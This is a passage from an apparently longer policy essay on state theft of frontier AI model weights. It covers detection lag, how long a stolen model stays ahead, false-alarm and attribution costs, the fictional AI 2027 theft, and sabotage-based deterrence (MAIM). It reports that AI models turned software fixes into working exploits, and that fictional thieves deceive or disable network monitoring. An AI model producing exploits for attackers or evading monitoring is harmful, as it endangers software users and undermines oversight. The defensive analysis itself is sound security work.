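|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the transfer | Minutes to hours | The developer's engineer on duty, or an automatic block | That an unexplained transfer is under way |
| Close the entry route and prevent a second theft | Days | The developer, its security firm and its cloud provider | How the intruder got in and what access remains |
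| Preserve logs and warn other developers | Days to weeks | The developer and a cybersecurity agency | Which machines, accounts and addresses the intruder used |
| Fix software flaws the stolen model could find | Weeks | Software makers and their customers | What the model can do, and that a hostile state probably has it |
| Change release plans, chip controls or defence planning | Months | The developer, and trade and defence officials | Which model the thief has and how widely it can run it |
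| Impose sanctions or retaliate in other ways | No fixed limit | Governments | Who did it |

Stopping the transfer requires less knowledge than any other response. An engineer who sees terabytes going to an unfamiliar address can block the connection without knowing who is responsible, or even whether it is a theft. The time available to do this can range from minutes to months, depending on how fast the egress limit lets data leave the network. Blocking the connection after the whole file has left does not affect the copy already taken.

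Closing the intruder's entry routes protects the next model. The developer has to find all of them, including any the intruder adds during the investigation, as happened at one victim of the BRICKSTORM malware. Until they are all closed, the intruder can also collect research secrets.

Logs may expire while the investigation is still going on. Turning off automatic deletion costs very little, so a developer can do it at the first alert, before anyone knows what the alert means.

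Other developers can search their own records once they know which addresses and tools the intruder used, even if they don't know who it was. Official warnings can still be slow. In a public warning that Townsend covered in September 2026, three US security agencies described distillation that they said had begun about 20 months earlier. The agencies may have warned companies privately before that.

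### Repairing software before an attack

A state with a stolen model could use it to find flaws in other people's software. The developer still has a copy, so defenders can use the same model to look for the same flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how much this work changed within a few months, which Mozilla attributes to more capable models and its own better methods of separating real flaws from false reports.

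A fix protects users only after they install it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after releasing the fix, because some users are slow to update. That precaution is getting weaker, since AI models can work out the flaw from the fix itself. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Mythos Preview, the model produced eight working attacks. It produced another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows.

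A thief could do some of this without stolen weights. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the freely downloadable model GLM-5.3 turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Quick updates are therefore useful even if no one has stolen a model. News of a theft matters more for flaws that only the strongest models can find, because it gives software makers a reason to look for them now instead of next quarter. A government could protect its source by asking them to hurry without saying why.

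### Policy and punishment

A developer may restrict a powerful model to a few trusted companies to keep it from attackers. If a hostile state already has the weights, the restriction no longer stops that state from using the model, but it still prevents many defenders from using it. The developer might then reasonably give hospitals, power companies and software makers access sooner than planned.

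Chip controls can limit how widely a thief uses a model, but they can't stop the thief from running it, since a single server is enough for a small group. Officials need to know how many suitable chips the thief has, and they need time, because a new rule takes months to write and longer to affect a rival's supply. Defence planners similarly have to know what the model can do before they can make useful changes.

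Retaliation can come years later, because its purpose is to discourage the next theft. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group that operated from May 2018 until June 2026. The group got into laboratories of the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. The US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind the group's tools on 26 August 2026, almost two years after those intrusions and more than eight years after the group started work. Such a seizure can disrupt later operations but doesn't recover anything already taken.

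### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Suppose a stolen model gives the thief an advantage for *L* months, and the government lag is *D*. The time left to act while the advantage lasts is

time left = *L* − *D*, or nothing if *D* is greater than *L*

The thief's advantage ends when it could have a comparable model without stealing one. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, help estimate when that happens. The best of them are mostly Chinese, so the gap between them and the leading closed models is a fair guide to what China would gain from a theft. A state without strong developers of its own could also use them for free instead of stealing a model.

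Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones run from three to ten months. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months in the first part of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open model performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI measured the cyber gap at six to seven months.

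The US government's CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Six months is therefore a sensible middle value, and three months a pessimistic one.

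| Government lag | Time left if *L* is 6 months (182 days) | Time left if *L* is 3 months (91 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 181 days | 90 days |
| 25 days | 157 days | 66 days |
| 122 days | 60 days | None |

The longer lags are Mandiant's medians for victims alerted by an outsider and for espionage cases. Mandiant counts from when the intruder got in, not from when the copy was completed, so these medians are only stand-ins for the government lag.

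Responses also take time. If software makers and their customers need 45 days to write and install the most urgent fixes, a government that learns of the theft on day 122 still gains 15 days of protection when *L* is six months. A chip rule that takes 90 days would take effect a month too late.

A shorter lag helps only once it falls below *L*. Cutting it from 122 days to 92 raises the time left to prepare from 60 days to 90. But halving a lag of 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, leaves about 197, which is still two weeks longer than *L*. A government whose lag is usually over a year would have to cut it by more than half to gain any time to prepare.

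The median case can also be misleading. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for slow transfers, that the chance of discovery is the same every day and that half of all thefts are discovered within 122 days. The government would then learn of 40% of thefts within three months and 64% within six. Averaged over all thefts, it would have 20 days left if *L* is three months, though the median case leaves none, and 69 days left if *L* is six months. The real averages would be lower because some thefts are never discovered.

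The thief's advantage also depends on the date of the theft. The estimates of *L* compare release dates, so the advantage lasts two months longer if the model is stolen two months before its release, and two months less if it is stolen two months after. The advantage fades gradually. A state that used the model to speed up its own AI research would keep the results, and the copy stays dangerous to anyone who hasn't updated their software, since nobody can restore its safeguards or switch it off.

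### The theft in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* describes a theft that is detected almost immediately. In February 2027, Chinese spies copy a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, with the help of an employee's access. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. An AI agent monitoring network traffic notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. The scenario describes the signs of a state operation as "unmistakable".

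With *D* close to zero, the government has nearly all of *L* to use. It adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese AI project. The attacks do little damage because China has already cut the project's outside connections. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan. The quick alert allows almost every response except stopping the transfer, which would have been the most valuable.

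Some of this scenario fits the evidence. It puts OpenBrain at RAND's SL3 before the theft, and EconoTimes reports that reviewers placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level in December 2026. A quick alert is also believable, because the thieves take about 2.5 terabytes in two hours, and an average of 2.8 Gbit/s should stand out at a company with a working traffic alarm. But in the scenario's explanatory notes, the thieves deceive or disable the live monitoring, which isn't quite consistent with a quick alert.

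It is less plausible that the step from alert to recognition can be made faster. At both Google and OpenAI, staff took about three weeks after the company's own alarm to understand what had happened. The fast responses on record followed tips from outsiders. An AI agent might interpret an alarm faster than those companies' staff did, but nobody has shown this in a real theft of weights.

*AI 2027* also has Chinese intelligence inside OpenBrain for years before the theft without being caught, which is much closer to real cases. Only the final, hurried copying exposes the spies. A state facing a strict limit on outbound data would have to copy the weights slowly, and might go unnoticed for as long as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. The theft in the scenario is therefore a reasonable picture of a conspicuous theft that goes well for the defenders, but a poor basis for planning how much time a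 government will have.

### Acting on a false alarm or a wrong name

Every response costs something if nobody has stolen anything. Let *C* be the cost of acting when there was no theft, and *B* the benefit of acting when there was one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of a theft is above

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that blocking all large transfers for an hour costs a developer $2 million in lost business, and that saving the weights is worth $500 million. Blocking first is then worthwhile if more than 0.4% of alerts are real. In the earlier example, about one in 82 alerts (1.2%) from the narrow alarm on weight files was real, so the developer should block transfers first and investigate afterwards. If thefts happened only once every ten years, about one alert in 800 would be real, and a quick check before blocking would make more sense. An alarm on ordinary uploads, with one real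 alert in 24,000, should never cut off customers on its own.

Accusing a state requires much more certainty. If punishing the wrong government does three times as much harm as punishing the right one does good, officials should be at least 75% sure. They also have to allow for retaliation, which may follow even a correct accusation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

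Investigators can tell from an intruder's skill that they are well trained, but not who employs them. Google's analysts first linked BRICKSTORM to one group and later to another. The contractors Lee describes worked for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army, so identifying the hackers would not have shown which client wanted the data. AI tools may make it harder to identify who is responsible. After AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, the security firm that investigated could not tell which model the attackers had used. Lee reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a culprit.

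A wrong accusation can also harm individuals. Linwei Ding's espionage convictions did not stand, even after a full trial. An employer that publicly accused an engineer of espionage on weaker evidence could ruin an innocent person's career and make colleagues less willing to report mistakes.

Responders can take the most urgent steps before investigators agree on who stole the weights. They can block a transfer, save the logs, warn competitors and repair software. A government that held back a warning until it could name the thief would needlessly lose weeks. It would do better to send the technical details at once and make the accusation when the evidence is strong enough to withstand a denial.

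### Whether a shorter lag is worth paying for

Some would spend nearly all the money on prevention instead, because nobody can recall a stolen file and the thief has the same model whether the theft is discovered on day 10 or day 100. AISI makes a similar point about models with published weights, whose developers permanently lose the chance to monitor users or withdraw the model. Comparing *L* and *D* also gives this view some support. If a government's lag is over a year and a stolen model is outdated in six months, cutting the lag by a few weeks still leaves no time to prepare.

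But a developer has more than one model to lose. If it finishes a new one every four months, an intruder who stays for 393 days could take three, perhaps four. An intruder discovered after 25 days will probably get only one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain responds to the theft by closing fast connections out of its data centres, so that a similar theft would take more than three months, and China steals no more of its models. Without the alert, the company would have had less reason to accept slower connections.

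A developer that never learns of a theft may also keep trusting the controls that failed. Its government may trust them too, and might set chip controls and plan its defences on the assumption that a rival is six months behind. If they discover the theft after *L* has passed, they can still correct these mistakes, even if it is too late to prepare for the model itself.

Companies that can't yet keep out a capable state have the strongest reason to invest in prevention, and they should probably spend their first extra dollar on measures such as egress limits, which also give alarms more time to detect a theft. Expensive tools that only reveal a theft afterwards are useful mainly for protecting later models, and a developer should judge them on that.

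### Deterrence through sabotage

Prompt knowledge matters even more for the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper about AI that is vastly better than people at almost all intellectual tasks. If only one state had such a system, it might be able to overpower every other country. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises not to, so they would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects such sabotage, none gains much by racing for sole control. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

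MAIM works only if states can see what their rivals are doing, and it relies on espionage for much of this. The proposal includes stealing model weights among the covert steps a worried state might take. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, suggests that a country with weak AI developers, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On that view, a theft could sometimes lower the risk of war, but only if the thief didn't use the model to start a race of its own.

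A late discovery can also undermine the arrangement by leaving the victim too little time to respond. Suppose a state steals a model good enough to run AI research without people, and the victim's government learns of it 122 days later. If getting from that model to superintelligence takes a year, the government has about eight months to respond. If it takes three months, the government finds out too late. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections say this step would take months to years. They acknowledge that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, in which case almost any realistic lag would be too long.

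AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed comparatively little computing power. An agency may respond too late if it misses such an advance, or attack without cause if it mistakes an ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for dominance. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that states could not monitor the proposed red lines, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

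Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* criticises the analogy between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the argument he made with Oscar Delaney that retaliation and attribution would be less reliable under MAIM. They reply that MAIM needs neither, because the threat is to disrupt a dangerous project in advance, and a state that expects sabotage has reason to hold back regardless of who might carry it out.

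That answer is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to escalate in steps, so that each act of sabotage signals growing alarm. A government can't respond sensibly to a signal if it doesn't know who sent it, or if it mistakes the sabotage for a software fault. The answer also doesn't help to deter theft, because threatening to punish thieves is pointless unless somebody can identify them afterwards.

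Escalation may be the most serious difficulty. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They add that a threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state, because giving up its AI project would leave it about as badly off as having the project destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries these risks, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce them. They are right that the danger doesn't begin with MAIM, but a policy of planned sabotage gives states more occasions to act on bad information, and inspections that might prevent this don't yet exist.

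Better security could make the threat more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Developers can still protect their weights. An egress limit makes copying harder without making a data centre harder to disable, so a country could guard against theft and remain open to the disruption that MAIM requires. Isolating the whole project, as China does in *AI 2027*, would protect it against both theft and disruption.

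Rehman's co-authors, Mazarr and Mueller, have each proposed an approach that relies less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to withstand disruption, so that a rival gains less from attacking it. Resilience is useful when thefts take months to discover, because a hospital with up-to-date software and working backups is better protected against attacks that use a stolen model even if its government never learns of the theft. But this protection takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a theft will start too late.
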